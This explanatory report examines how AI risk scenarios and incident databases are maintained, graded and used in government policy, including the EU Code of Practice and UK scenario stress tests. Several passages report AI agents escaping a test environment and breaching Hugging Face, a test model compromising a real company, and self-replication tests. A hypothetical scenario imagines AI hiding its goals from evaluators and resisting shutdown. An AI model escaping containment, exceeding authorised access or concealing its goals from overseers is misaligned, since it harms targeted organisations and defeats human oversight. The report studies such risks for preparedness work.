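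The dates can mislead too. Another item from 10 November is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. The monitor lists the item as an incident because the breach did harm, so anyone counting incidents by month would count the June breach under November.

The OECD aptly calls the site an "automated media discourse monitor". It also notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both are trends in news coverage and may not reflect changes in the incidents themselves. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are getting a smaller share of it, but a theme can lose coverage because editors lose interest in it.

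Neither people nor software can collect information that companies don't disclose. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, attributes much of this secrecy to the law. He points out that if a company writes an honest account of how its AI hurt someone, the victim's lawyer could use it as evidence in court. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software flaws.

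### Model tests and expert updates

Capability monitors can report changes before anything goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, and its results are useful for the capability field of an entry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can finish alone, measured by how long they take a human expert. That length grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and the institute estimates that it doubled about every eight months. If that pace continued, the figure would have passed four hours by the autumn of 2026, and an entry that still quotes an hour would be badly out of date.

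Concordia AI's platform measures safeguards as well as abilities. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index for loss of control had risen by 50% in a year and the one for cyber offence by 31%. The index has no natural unit, so a 50% rise doesn't mean a catastrophe is 50% more likely. A maintainer can treat a rise as a reason to recheck an entry, but can't use its size to scale the entry's probability.

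Tests also don't measure real-world harm. For the grid scenario, they can show that a model finds flaws in software, but not whether an extremist group will use the model or whether the operator's engineers will notice the attack. The UK institute acknowledges that its tests leave out some of what determines real-world impact. A model may also be able to do something but not attempt it unprompted. In the institute's simplified tests of whether AI can copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

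The International AI Safety Report is updated more slowly. Its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter Key Updates in between. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November 2025 update covered technical safeguards and risk management. With these updates, policymakers don't have to wait a year for a considered summary of recent research. But the updates are organised by topic, so somebody still has to work out which scenarios a new finding affects, and they can only summarise research that others have already published.

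### Revising an entry after the Hugging Face breach

Events in the summer of 2026 were a hard test for all four methods. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. It didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI identified its own models five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

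Identifying the culprit also changed the risk class. On 17 July, a compiler could reasonably have filed the breach under misuse, assuming a criminal had sent the agent. By 22 July, it was clearly a malfunction. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry from before OpenAI came forward, uses the phrase "malfunction or misuse". That wording may well have stayed there, because software writes an entry's summary when the entry is first published, according to the OECD's description of its method.

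Two more OECD entries from July cover the same breach: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), the second of which also mentions a breach at another company, Modal. The OECD had warned of such duplication. Its software adds articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a story that develops over weeks can look like several incidents.

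The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* is one record with 12 reports and a series of dated notes. The last note is from 25 September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of what the agents had done. This format is much easier to use, but it needs an editor who goes back to old records.

Suppose a compiler had written an entry in March 2026 about AI agents that act outside their authorised limits. It might change like this.

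| Field | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | A developer tests AI agents in a closed environment | The environment has a way out that the developer hasn't noticed |
| Actor | One agent | Hundreds of agents that coordinate |
| Capability required | Breaking into a real company without human help, as suggested by tests | The same ability, now demonstrated on a real company |
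| Steps | Agents get out, break into another company, avoid detection and do catastrophic damage | Agents have got out and broken in; the developer missed it for days, but the victim caught it |
| Harm | Catastrophic | No change, because the real breach did nothing on this scale |
| Evidence | Test scores | The incident record and both companies' accounts |
| Intervention points | The developer's barriers | Also the developer's monitoring and the victim's detection systems |
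| Date | Last checked in March | Last checked in October |

The probabilities need more thought. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the March entry gave a 0.02 chance of such a breach within a year and a 0.01 chance that a breach would become catastrophic. The product is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. After July, nobody would defend the 0.02. If the compiler raises it to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the product becomes 0.009, which is 45 times the original figure.

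That is probably too large an increase. The compiler chose 0.01 while imagining a rare and alarming event. If breaches turn out to be common, the typical one is likely to be milder and the 0.01 should come down, but one contained breach isn't enough to tell by how much. Hugging Face is also a technology company, and its own AI-based system raised the alarm, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A hospital or a small power company might not have noticed the breach.

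Later cases help show which parts of the entry are general. The AI Incident Database lists an Anthropic research model that reportedly compromised a real company's application during a test, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. It also lists unsanctioned agent behaviour during the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests, so the problem is not confined to one developer. But all of these agents were in tests, where people examine the logs closely afterwards, so a compiler can learn little from them about how often agents exceed their limits in an ordinary office.

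Better incident records would help maintainers keep a collection up to date. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies that use agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent can use, and give them to investigators on request. Without logs, a maintainer may know that an agent did something forbidden but not which step of the pathway failed.

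### Grading a scenario with dates

Scenarios with a timetable are easier to check. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes AI progress in steps of a few months until AI systems do most AI research. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, graded the predictions for 2025. For predictions with numbers, the group compared actual progress with predicted progress. For example, if a scenario predicts that a test score will rise from 40 to 60 in a year and the score reaches only 53, progress was 13/20, or 65%, of the predicted pace. Overall, the group found that progress on these predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on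 pace.

A reader can use that figure to shift the later dates. An event that the scenario places 30 months after publication, in October 2027, would instead come after

30 ÷ 0.65 = 46 months,

or in about February 2029. But the shift assumes a constant pace, and *AI 2027* depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over research. A modest delay in the early stages could therefore turn into a much longer or shorter one later.

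The grade also covers the easiest part of the scenario. Better test scores in 2025 are consistent with both endings, and with many futures with neither. The authors marked their own work, and had to use judgement for the predictions without numbers. Publishing the grade was still good practice, because outsiders can dispute each mark.

A compiler can make any entry gradable by adding a few dated milestones and naming the source for judging each one. For the grid attack, one milestone might be that a freely downloadable model will complete a particular set of hacking tasks in the UK institute's tests by December 2027. If the model arrives in 2029, the predicted date was too early, and the maintainer changes it. If operators have disconnected their control systems from their office computers by then, a necessary step in the scenario is no longer possible, and the maintainer should retire the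 scenario or find another route for the attack.

### When the money runs out

Maintenance takes more time than most publishers plan for. If a collection has 200 full scenarios and each takes two hours to check every three months, checking alone takes 1,600 hours a year, close to a full-time job. A small grant such as AI Risk Explorer's would also have to cover writing the scenarios and running the website.

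Popularity raises the cost of maintaining a collection. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports that hosting costs for the AI Incident Database jumped in December 2025 because of heavy traffic. In November, visitors had transferred enough data to download the whole database almost 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that charitable grants suit routine maintenance. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier explainer from the Washington research centre CSET, describes the donations that fund incident databases as inconsistent.

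McGregor's alternative is sponsorship from firms that sell AI governance and compliance services, starting with a one-year trial. Sponsors get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". This could provide steadier money, but these firms stand to sell more when AI looks dangerous. The database would need a published rule that sponsors have no say in which incidents it includes or how editors describe them.

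A collection can also fail if it relies on another collection that stops being updated. The MIT tracker gets all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. If that database's editors stopped work, MIT's charts would stay online but show a sharp drop in AI incidents, even if just as many were happening.

When a fixed-term grant ends, the website usually stays online after the staff leave, because hosting a few hundred pages is cheap. The pages look the same whether somebody checked them last week or two years ago. While there is still money, a maintainer can put the date of the last check on every entry, offer the whole collection as a download, and agree on who may take it over. Otherwise, an official in 2028 could find the March 2026 entry on AI agents, read that such breaches had happened only in tests, and have no reason to doubt it.

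## Who in government consults these collections, and what shows it

An out-of-date entry does harm only if somebody relies on it. Publishers often say that policymakers use their collections, but the evidence varies widely in strength. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | People opened the website | Whether any of them work in government |
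| Citations | A writer knew of the collection | Whether the writer's conclusions depended on it |
| Statements by users | A particular person read it or found it useful | Whether that person then did anything differently |
| Text carried into a rule | Material from the collection now has official force | Whether the rule would have been the same anyway |
| A decision that would otherwise have gone differently | The collection changed an outcome | How often this happens |

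The last kind of evidence is hard to get because it requires knowing what would have happened without the scenario. If a minister reads the grid scenario and orders the operator to separate its networks, someone still has to show that the minister wouldn't have given the same order anyway, perhaps because of an ordinary cyberattack the month before.

### MIT's account of its own users

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page reports more than 370,000 website users, 800,000 views and 360 citations. That is about two views per user, although someone who copies the Repository's spreadsheet could use it for weeks without returning to the site. The site is one of the top results for searches on AI risks, so many of the visitors are probably students, journalists and consultants.

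According to the page, policymakers and governments use the work to map risks and policies, to inform risk assessments and as a shared reference in discussions, but it doesn't name a government that has done any of these things. Its figures on influence list two US agencies only as places where the team gave talks: the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. An article from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, suggests that policymakers could use the Repository to guide them in developing and enacting regulations, but that describes an intended use.

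The page also has statements from six users, none of whom lists a government job. The most specific comes from Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Its head of AI says the company used the Repository as a starting point for its own risk classification, part of a product that links more than 80 risk scenarios to more than 100 controls. A similarly detailed account from a ministry would show that at least one government uses the Repository.

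Some government use probably leaves no public trace. A civil servant can copy a few classes into an internal briefing without citing them, and people take ideas with them when they change jobs. Peter Wallich, one of the initiative's advisers, used to prepare briefings on advanced AI for senior people in the UK government. Neither possibility is evidence that the Repository has shaped a policy. MIT's public evidence of use inside governments consists only of page views, talks and its own general claim.

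### Briefings for parliaments

Members of parliament rarely have time to search a database, so they depend on other people's summaries. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a UK public body that supports parliaments and political parties abroad, published one before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The policy brief, *A democratic approach to global AI safety* (Read, 2023), covers the role of parliaments in governing AI and lists catastrophic risks in an annex.

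The list in Read (2023), *Annex A*, has the same four headings as the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, from malicious use to rogue AIs. Read credits them to the Center for AI Safety, which published the overview, but doesn't name the overview. The list therefore comes from the Center's work, though Read may have taken it from a web page or another summary instead of the overview.

The annex leaves out much of the detail. It has eleven one-line examples, such as "Leaked AI systems", and doesn't explain how a leak would lead to a catastrophe or who could prevent it. It also includes two short stories by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In one, an AI system meant to cure cancer gives everyone tumours to test drugs faster. The story explains why a badly specified goal is dangerous, but it gives a parliament little to act on.

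Read also gives the sceptics' side, so legislators who read the annex at least learn that experts dispute the list. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it premature to discuss the safety of human-level AI before anyone had a design for even "dog-level" AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute argued that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI is already causing.

The annex is good evidence of a citation, but it doesn't show that a member of parliament used the list, and the Foundation only advises parliaments. In the *Foreword*, Smith (2023) welcomes the summit's results, including a joint declaration and agreements on safety testing, but the brief could have been well timed without affecting any of them.

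### A vice-president who read *AI 2027*

The best-known statement by a politician is about a single scenario, *AI 2027*. In a New York Times interview published in May 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, Daniel Kokotajlo.

Vance's statement that he read *AI 2027* is stronger evidence than page views, because it comes directly from a powerful reader, but it doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, and Vance replied that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. That answer fits *AI 2027*, in which a race with China makes it harder to slow down. But many people in Washington worried about such a race before the scenario came out, so Vance might have given the same answer without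 reading it.

### A list of risks for Spain

Officials who draft or test rules need descriptions of risks that are specific enough to regulate. In 2023, ORCG tried to provide such descriptions for Spain, which was preparing to host the first regulatory sandbox for the EU's AI Act. A sandbox is a controlled trial in which companies and officials try out rules before they take effect.

The group, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, reviewed the literature and asked four outside experts which concrete risks EU policymakers should keep in mind when they design regulations and audits. It listed nine, each with a one-line example. For instance, the example for "job market disruption" is a 10% rise in unemployment over a year, and the example for "faulty automation of critical processes" is an accidental nuclear attack by a fully automated command system.

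The group assumed that policymakers would pay too little attention to anything that sounded speculative, so it tied each long-term risk to modest existing evidence. It also put clarity ahead of completeness, leaving out several risks as too speculative or too narrow, including the emissions and resource use of AI training. The experts in MIT's later survey rated environmental harm among the five risks most likely to cause a catastrophe even after mitigation. That rating was shaky, but the contrast shows how much a short list depends on who chooses the items.

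Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023) includes a version with eight of the risks, along with nine recommendations. The report uses its classes of risk to set what each measure should cover, which makes it more useful to an official than a list of dangers alone. It recommends that audits concentrate on harm from the AI systems themselves, and that red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a system cause harm, also cover misuse by people.

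The report also recommended that the EU bring foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, into the scope of the AI Act. The final Act has rules for general-purpose models, but this isn't evidence that the report influenced it. As ORCG later noted, the European Parliament's draft had already partly addressed the most advanced models.

In its review of 2024, ORCG reports that it took part in several working groups for the EU's code of practice and had contact with AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI. It doesn't claim that either adopted its text. Contact with officials could lead to influence, but it isn't evidence of any of the five kinds. The closest thing to a user's statement is a comment under the group's online post, from someone who expected the list to inform their own work "significantly". It is unclear from the comment whether that person worked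 in government.

### Four risks that companies must assess

A list has the most force when a regulator puts it into rules, because companies then have to deal with every item. The EU did this in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code gives them a voluntary way to comply. Its drafters assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

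As CSET explains, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must write scenarios for each risk they identify.

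Under the relevant part of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company then analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable, using criteria it has already written down and justified. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the EU market, and report its work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. It must also estimate when its future models might reach a more dangerous level.

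For the grid attack, a developer would have to test how well its model finds software flaws and consider what an extremist group could do after removing the safeguards. These requirements cover the early steps of the pathway. The Code doesn't apply to the grid operator, so it can't require engineers to practise restarting the grid by hand.

The list of risks changed considerably in eight months.

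| First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | The same | The same |
| Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research and development | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate item |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
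| Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | No separate item |

A third draft followed in March 2025. METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, drew mainly on that draft for its *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document for AI companies. The framework already lists the final four risks, so discrimination was probably off the list by then.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by independent drafters, explains that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves. This may be why the ability to automate AI research, which is a capability, is no longer listed separately. Discrimination may have been dropped because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a fairly simple program can discriminate against job applicants.

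A company that follows the final Code can't skip cyber offence, which is on the list, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, which was taken off. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the second draft for a similar split between risks that companies had to treat as systemic and those, such as surveillance, that they only had to consider. The analysis also pointed out that although election interference was on the list, as an example of manipulation, a company still had a lot of room to decide whether its model posed a large enough threat.

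### Where the EU's list came from

The second draft gives the drafters' reasons for choosing the risks. One is "coverage", meaning that major international documents should already recognise the risk. The draft gives four examples: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, the interim International AI Safety Report, an interim report from a United Nations advisory body, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

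This is the clearest documented link between descriptions of AI risk and a rule. It comes close to a case of text being carried into a rule, but the drafters used the four documents as evidence that a risk is widely recognised and don't credit them with any particular wording. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had already listed its six risks five weeks before these reasons appeared, and had asked readers to suggest criteria. The drafters say they used these reasons to create the list, but an outsider can't check whether the reasons came first.

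The link also doesn't show that any of the four documents changed a decision. Experts had warned about AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks in many places, so both would probably have been on the list even if any one of the four documents had never existed. The comments on the drafts make it even harder to trace what caused a change. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

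MIT's Repository isn't among the four examples, although the Code's first draft came out three months after it. Both classify risks by who causes them and whether anyone intends the harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who praises the Repository on MIT's website, chaired one of the Code's working groups, but his group dealt with technical safeguards, and another was responsible for identifying risks. Actor and intent are also such obvious ways to classify harm that two teams could easily choose them independently.

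The coverage test makes it hard for a collection to have influence where it can add most, which is on new risks. Widely recognised risks pass easily, but a new one may fail because few documents mention it. For example, few of the documents in MIT's Repository mention risks from AI systems interacting with each other. The second draft lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk, but not among the five risks that companies had to assess.

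The first draft suggested that the Code could stay current by referring companies to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and risk registers, and expecting companies to monitor them. A new entry could then affect what a company has to consider without anyone rewriting the Code. This arrangement would also give the editors of those databases some of a regulator's power, so companies would have good reason to ask who chose the entries and who paid for the work.

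Once a list is in the rules, it starts to shape other work. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, uses the Code's four risks as categories in a review of safety benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. If the people who build and fund tests use the same categories, the four risks will become easier to measure, and other risks may look less serious just because there is less data about them.

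Staff at the AI Office may not have time to use a living database, though the Office is an obvious reader for one. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that officials there constantly face urgent deadlines, so it is "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what they mean for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff. Without that unit or something like it, even a fully up-to-date database could have no regular reader in the Office.

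### Summits and circular citations

International bodies mostly use collections as background for reports and meetings. MIT points out that the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit, both cite its work. The best evidence of use by a government-backed project is only that it cites MIT's work. The Paris Peace Forum, another international body, has listed the Repository among its projects. Slattery and colleagues write there that it aims to help decision-makers in government, research and industry, but this isn't evidence that any of them used it.

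The citations are also circular, since the International AI Safety Report cites MIT's work and MIT's Repository includes the report's 2025 edition as a source. Nothing is wrong with that, but a reader who finds the same risk in both may think that two teams identified it independently. The EU's coverage test could make the problem worse if a future version of the Code treated the report and the Repository as separate signs of recognition, because one passage in the report could then count twice.

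### The missing evaluation

Neither MIT nor ORCG points to an independent evaluation of its influence on governments. Both describe their own work and have an interest in showing funders that policymakers value it. One of MIT's researchers is leading what the initiative calls the first "ecosystem-wide" study of how people interact with AI incident data. If it is the first, there has been little systematic study of even who uses incident databases and for what.

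A government could run a simple evaluation by asking two similar groups of officials to recommend ways to protect the power grid and giving only one group the grid scenario. If the officials who had read it were much more likely to recommend training engineers to restart the grid by hand, the scenario would probably have changed their advice. This would be better evidence of the scenario's influence than 800,000 page views, though the test would need enough officials to rule out chance, and a minister could still ignore the advice.

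## Testing policies and crisis plans against a set of scenarios

A scenario about one attack on the power grid can suggest a measure, such as training engineers to restart the grid by hand, but it can't show whether the measure would still help if events took a different course. To find that out, a government needs a stress test, which checks how a policy or plan would perform in each of several scenarios.

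To stress-test a policy, a team first chooses a few scenarios that differ in ways that could change the result. For example, an attack by extremists and a blackout caused by the operator's own AI system call for different kinds of prevention. The team then states the policy precisely enough that someone could tell if it had failed. It traces what happens to the policy in each scenario, records where things go wrong, and revises the policy. It then has to test the revised version against every scenario again, because a change that helps in one can do harm in another.

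### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026. It contains a set of scenarios made for this purpose, which combine six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. Aldane (2026) reported on it three weeks later in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
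|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries make leading models and people can get them cheaply. A high score for security means AI mostly behaves as intended and serious misuse is rarer. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026.

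In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the public is wary, and job losses are mostly among junior staff. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, and criminals and hostile states use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, people still supervise it, and allied countries agree on safety standards. Transformation Economy has AI as capable as Augmented Growth's, but two US companies dominate the market and UK unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at almost every mental task from 2029, have hidden goals, and control critical systems.

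The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that a team can add its own policy and see what difference it makes. The scenarios therefore describe what could happen if the government doesn't respond, and quoting one as a forecast ignores that condition.

Suppose the government plans to require developers to test every new model for hacking ability and to hold back any model that could help someone bring down a power grid. A first trace might go like this.

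| Scenario | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Developers comply, but the rule adds little because defenders mostly keep up with attackers |
| Open Frontier | Western rules have little hold over the leading Chinese models, and attackers strip the safeguards from models they download |
| Augmented Growth | Allies apply similar rules, though nobody can be sure that every country complies |
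| Transformation Economy | There are only two main companies to inspect, but both are American and the UK has little leverage |
| Take-Off | Test results look reassuring because the leading system conceals its goals |

The rule has serious problems in three scenarios, for a different reason in each. A team could respond by adding a measure that doesn't depend on developers, such as training engineers to restart the grid by hand. In the second round, the team would find another weakness in the Take-Off scenario, where AI already controls critical systems and the training is useful only if engineers have manual controls that the AI can't override.

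The Government Office for Science recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, a team describes the future it wants in 2030 and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the other, the team adds a shock to a plan: a policy that everyone expected to work might fail, a trend might stop, or something unexpected might happen, including something good such as worldwide agreement on safety standards. The Office also asks teams to decide what they would measure to tell which scenario is getting closer.

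### What changed after 2023

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) was the earlier attempt. The office wrote it quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, outlined the scenarios in *Future risks of frontier AI* in October 2023, and published the full report online in April 2025. The team started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that contradicted themselves, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative, rather than the most likely.

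The 2026 edition treats job losses and how widely people use AI as separate uncertainties. It also includes a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, whereas the 2023 set deliberately had no largely favourable scenario. Without one, it is hard to notice when a rule is too strict, because a burdensome precaution looks sensible in every scenario.

The revision also removed a useful combination of high capability and wide access. One of the 2023 scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", scored 5 for both, so the most powerful models were available to almost anyone. The office merged it into Take-Off, in which the main developers have stopped releasing models for download. In the new set, the only scenario with a 5 for distribution has a 1 for capability. A team can still test the grid attack in Open Frontier, where downloadable models are already very good at hacking, but the new set has no scenario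 in which anyone can download the most capable models.

The table also has no scenario in which AI is highly capable but little used, although laws, costs or public distrust could cause this. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the reasoning behind the table omits this combination too. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more use of AI.

The Department of Health and Social Care describes in the report how it used the new scenarios. It extended three of them (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about the extended versions. It dropped the other two because it assumed that advanced AI would arrive and wanted to know how the health system would cope with it.

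Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier made the exercise more manageable but also easier to pass. For example, a plan to train fewer radiologists because AI would read most scans might do well in all three remaining scenarios. But in Slow Burn, public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare, so the same plan could leave the country with too few radiologists. Open Frontier would have tested how hospitals cope with frequent cyberattacks on essential services. The account shows that a department used the scenarios, but it doesn't identify a policy that changed as a result.

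### Choosing between policies

A stress test often leaves several reasonable policies to choose from. Suppose the government can afford only one of three measures for the grid, and a team scores each from 0 to 10 for how much harm it would prevent. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Extremists attack the grid | The operator's AI cuts the power | A storm brings down the lines |
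|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate the office computers from the control systems | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: train engineers to restart the grid by hand | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: separate some of the computers and run a shorter training course | 7 | 3 | 2 |

A cautious minister might compare the worst result for each measure. The worst results are 0 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so the minister would pick B.

Another minister might want to avoid regretting the government's choice. Regret here is the gap between a measure's score and the best score available in the same scenario. The best scores in the three scenarios are 10, 4 and 4.

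| Measure | Regret in each scenario | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 4 | 4 |
| B | 6, 0, 0 | 6 |
| C | 3, 1, 2 | 3 |

C has the smallest maximum regret. B was the safest choice under the first rule but has the largest maximum regret, because it does much worse than the best option if extremists attack.

A third minister might believe that 80% of serious blackouts would come from attacks and 10% from each of the other causes. The weighted averages are:

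A: (0.8 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) = 8

B: (0.8 × 4) + (0.1 × 4) + (0.1 × 4) = 4

C: (0.8 × 7) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.1 × 2) = 6.1

This minister picks A. All three ministers accept the same scenarios and the same scores, so more research into either wouldn't settle their disagreement. They need a decision rule, which is a judgement about how much to fear the worst case and how far to trust the percentages. Without one, they can rule out a measure only if another measure beats it in every scenario. For example, a measure that scored 3 in all three scenarios would lose to B whichever rule the minister used.

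The percentages don't have to be exact. If the AI failure and the storm are equally likely, A has the highest average whenever attacks cause more than about 45% of blackouts. C is best between a third and 45%, and B is best below a third. Two experts who estimate that share at 60% and 90% can therefore agree on A.

A simple average isn't neutral, even if no one gives percentages, as in the case for acting without probabilities. With equal weights, B and C tie at 4. If someone splits the attack into a January scenario and a July scenario with the same scores, the averages become 5 for A, 4 for B and 4.75 for C, so A wins even though the danger hasn't changed.

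The regret rule can be manipulated too. Suppose an official adds a fourth measure that scores 10 against the operator's AI and 0 in the other two scenarios. Its largest regret is 10, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score in the middle column from 4 to 10, which increases C's largest regret to 7, so the rule now picks B, whose largest regret is 6.

It is therefore safer to agree on the rule, the scenarios and the list of measures before anyone sees the scores. The Government Office for Science suggests, without prescribing a rule, that teams might prioritise actions that are useful in more than one scenario. This tends to favour measures like B.

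### One worst case for each risk

The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, describes a reasonable worst case for each risk. This is a severe but plausible version of the event, chosen after planners have excluded the most unlikely variations. For a power grid failure, it might be a six-day winter blackout rather than a year-long one. Planners then rank the risks by likelihood and impact.

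A single worst case gives everyone the same target, so hospitals and fuel suppliers can both plan for six days. But the crisis that comes may be severe in a different way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic flu, which topped the register from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for flu and then faced COVID-19, and its preparations hadn't allowed for spread by people without symptoms. An official review later advised the government to consider a wider range of scenarios and how risks affect one another.

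According to Mengesha and colleagues, the register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that can make other emergencies worse, rather than an acute risk, a sudden event that needs an emergency response. The more detailed assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The probability limit wouldn't exclude the invented grid attack, which would succeed in roughly 1.8% of years on the earlier figures, but the two-year limit would exclude the events of Take-Off, which begin in 2029.

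Existing plans for blackouts may still work when AI is the cause. Existing plans are less adequate for an event with no older equivalent, such as an AI system that copies itself onto rented computers and resists shutdown. A plan for that would have to settle which agency takes charge and whether it can order the company renting out the computers to cut the system off.

### Planning by capability

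Mengesha and colleagues start from questions like these. In capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, planners work out what a government would need to be able to do in many different scenarios. The method therefore groups the two invented blackouts together, which the earlier classification schemes didn't.

The team used four classes of scenario: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, it picked three either-or questions for each class and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers. For cyber threats, the questions are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Eight combinations in each of four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the collection has 28, so some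 combinations are apparently empty.

For each capability and scenario, the raters answer yes or no to three questions: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. For the grid attack, manual restart would probably be highly effective with few side effects, but impossible to improvise, because nobody can train hundreds of engineers during a blackout.

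A government can apply several decision rules to the same ratings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of them. One rule counted only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis without serious side effects. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only one of the 28 scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in nine.

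This trial of the method is not yet a guide to spending, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities and no more than two people rated each one. The trial suggests that a government could start work before agreeing on a rule if the ranking stays similar under most rules. But the rules that gave similar rankings all set the same minimum for effectiveness, and the one that set a higher minimum gave a different ranking. Some of the agreement may come from how the team designed the rules.

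Two other findings are more useful, if larger trials confirm them. The raters thought a government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. As cheap first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that it already has working relationships with AI companies and regulators abroad.

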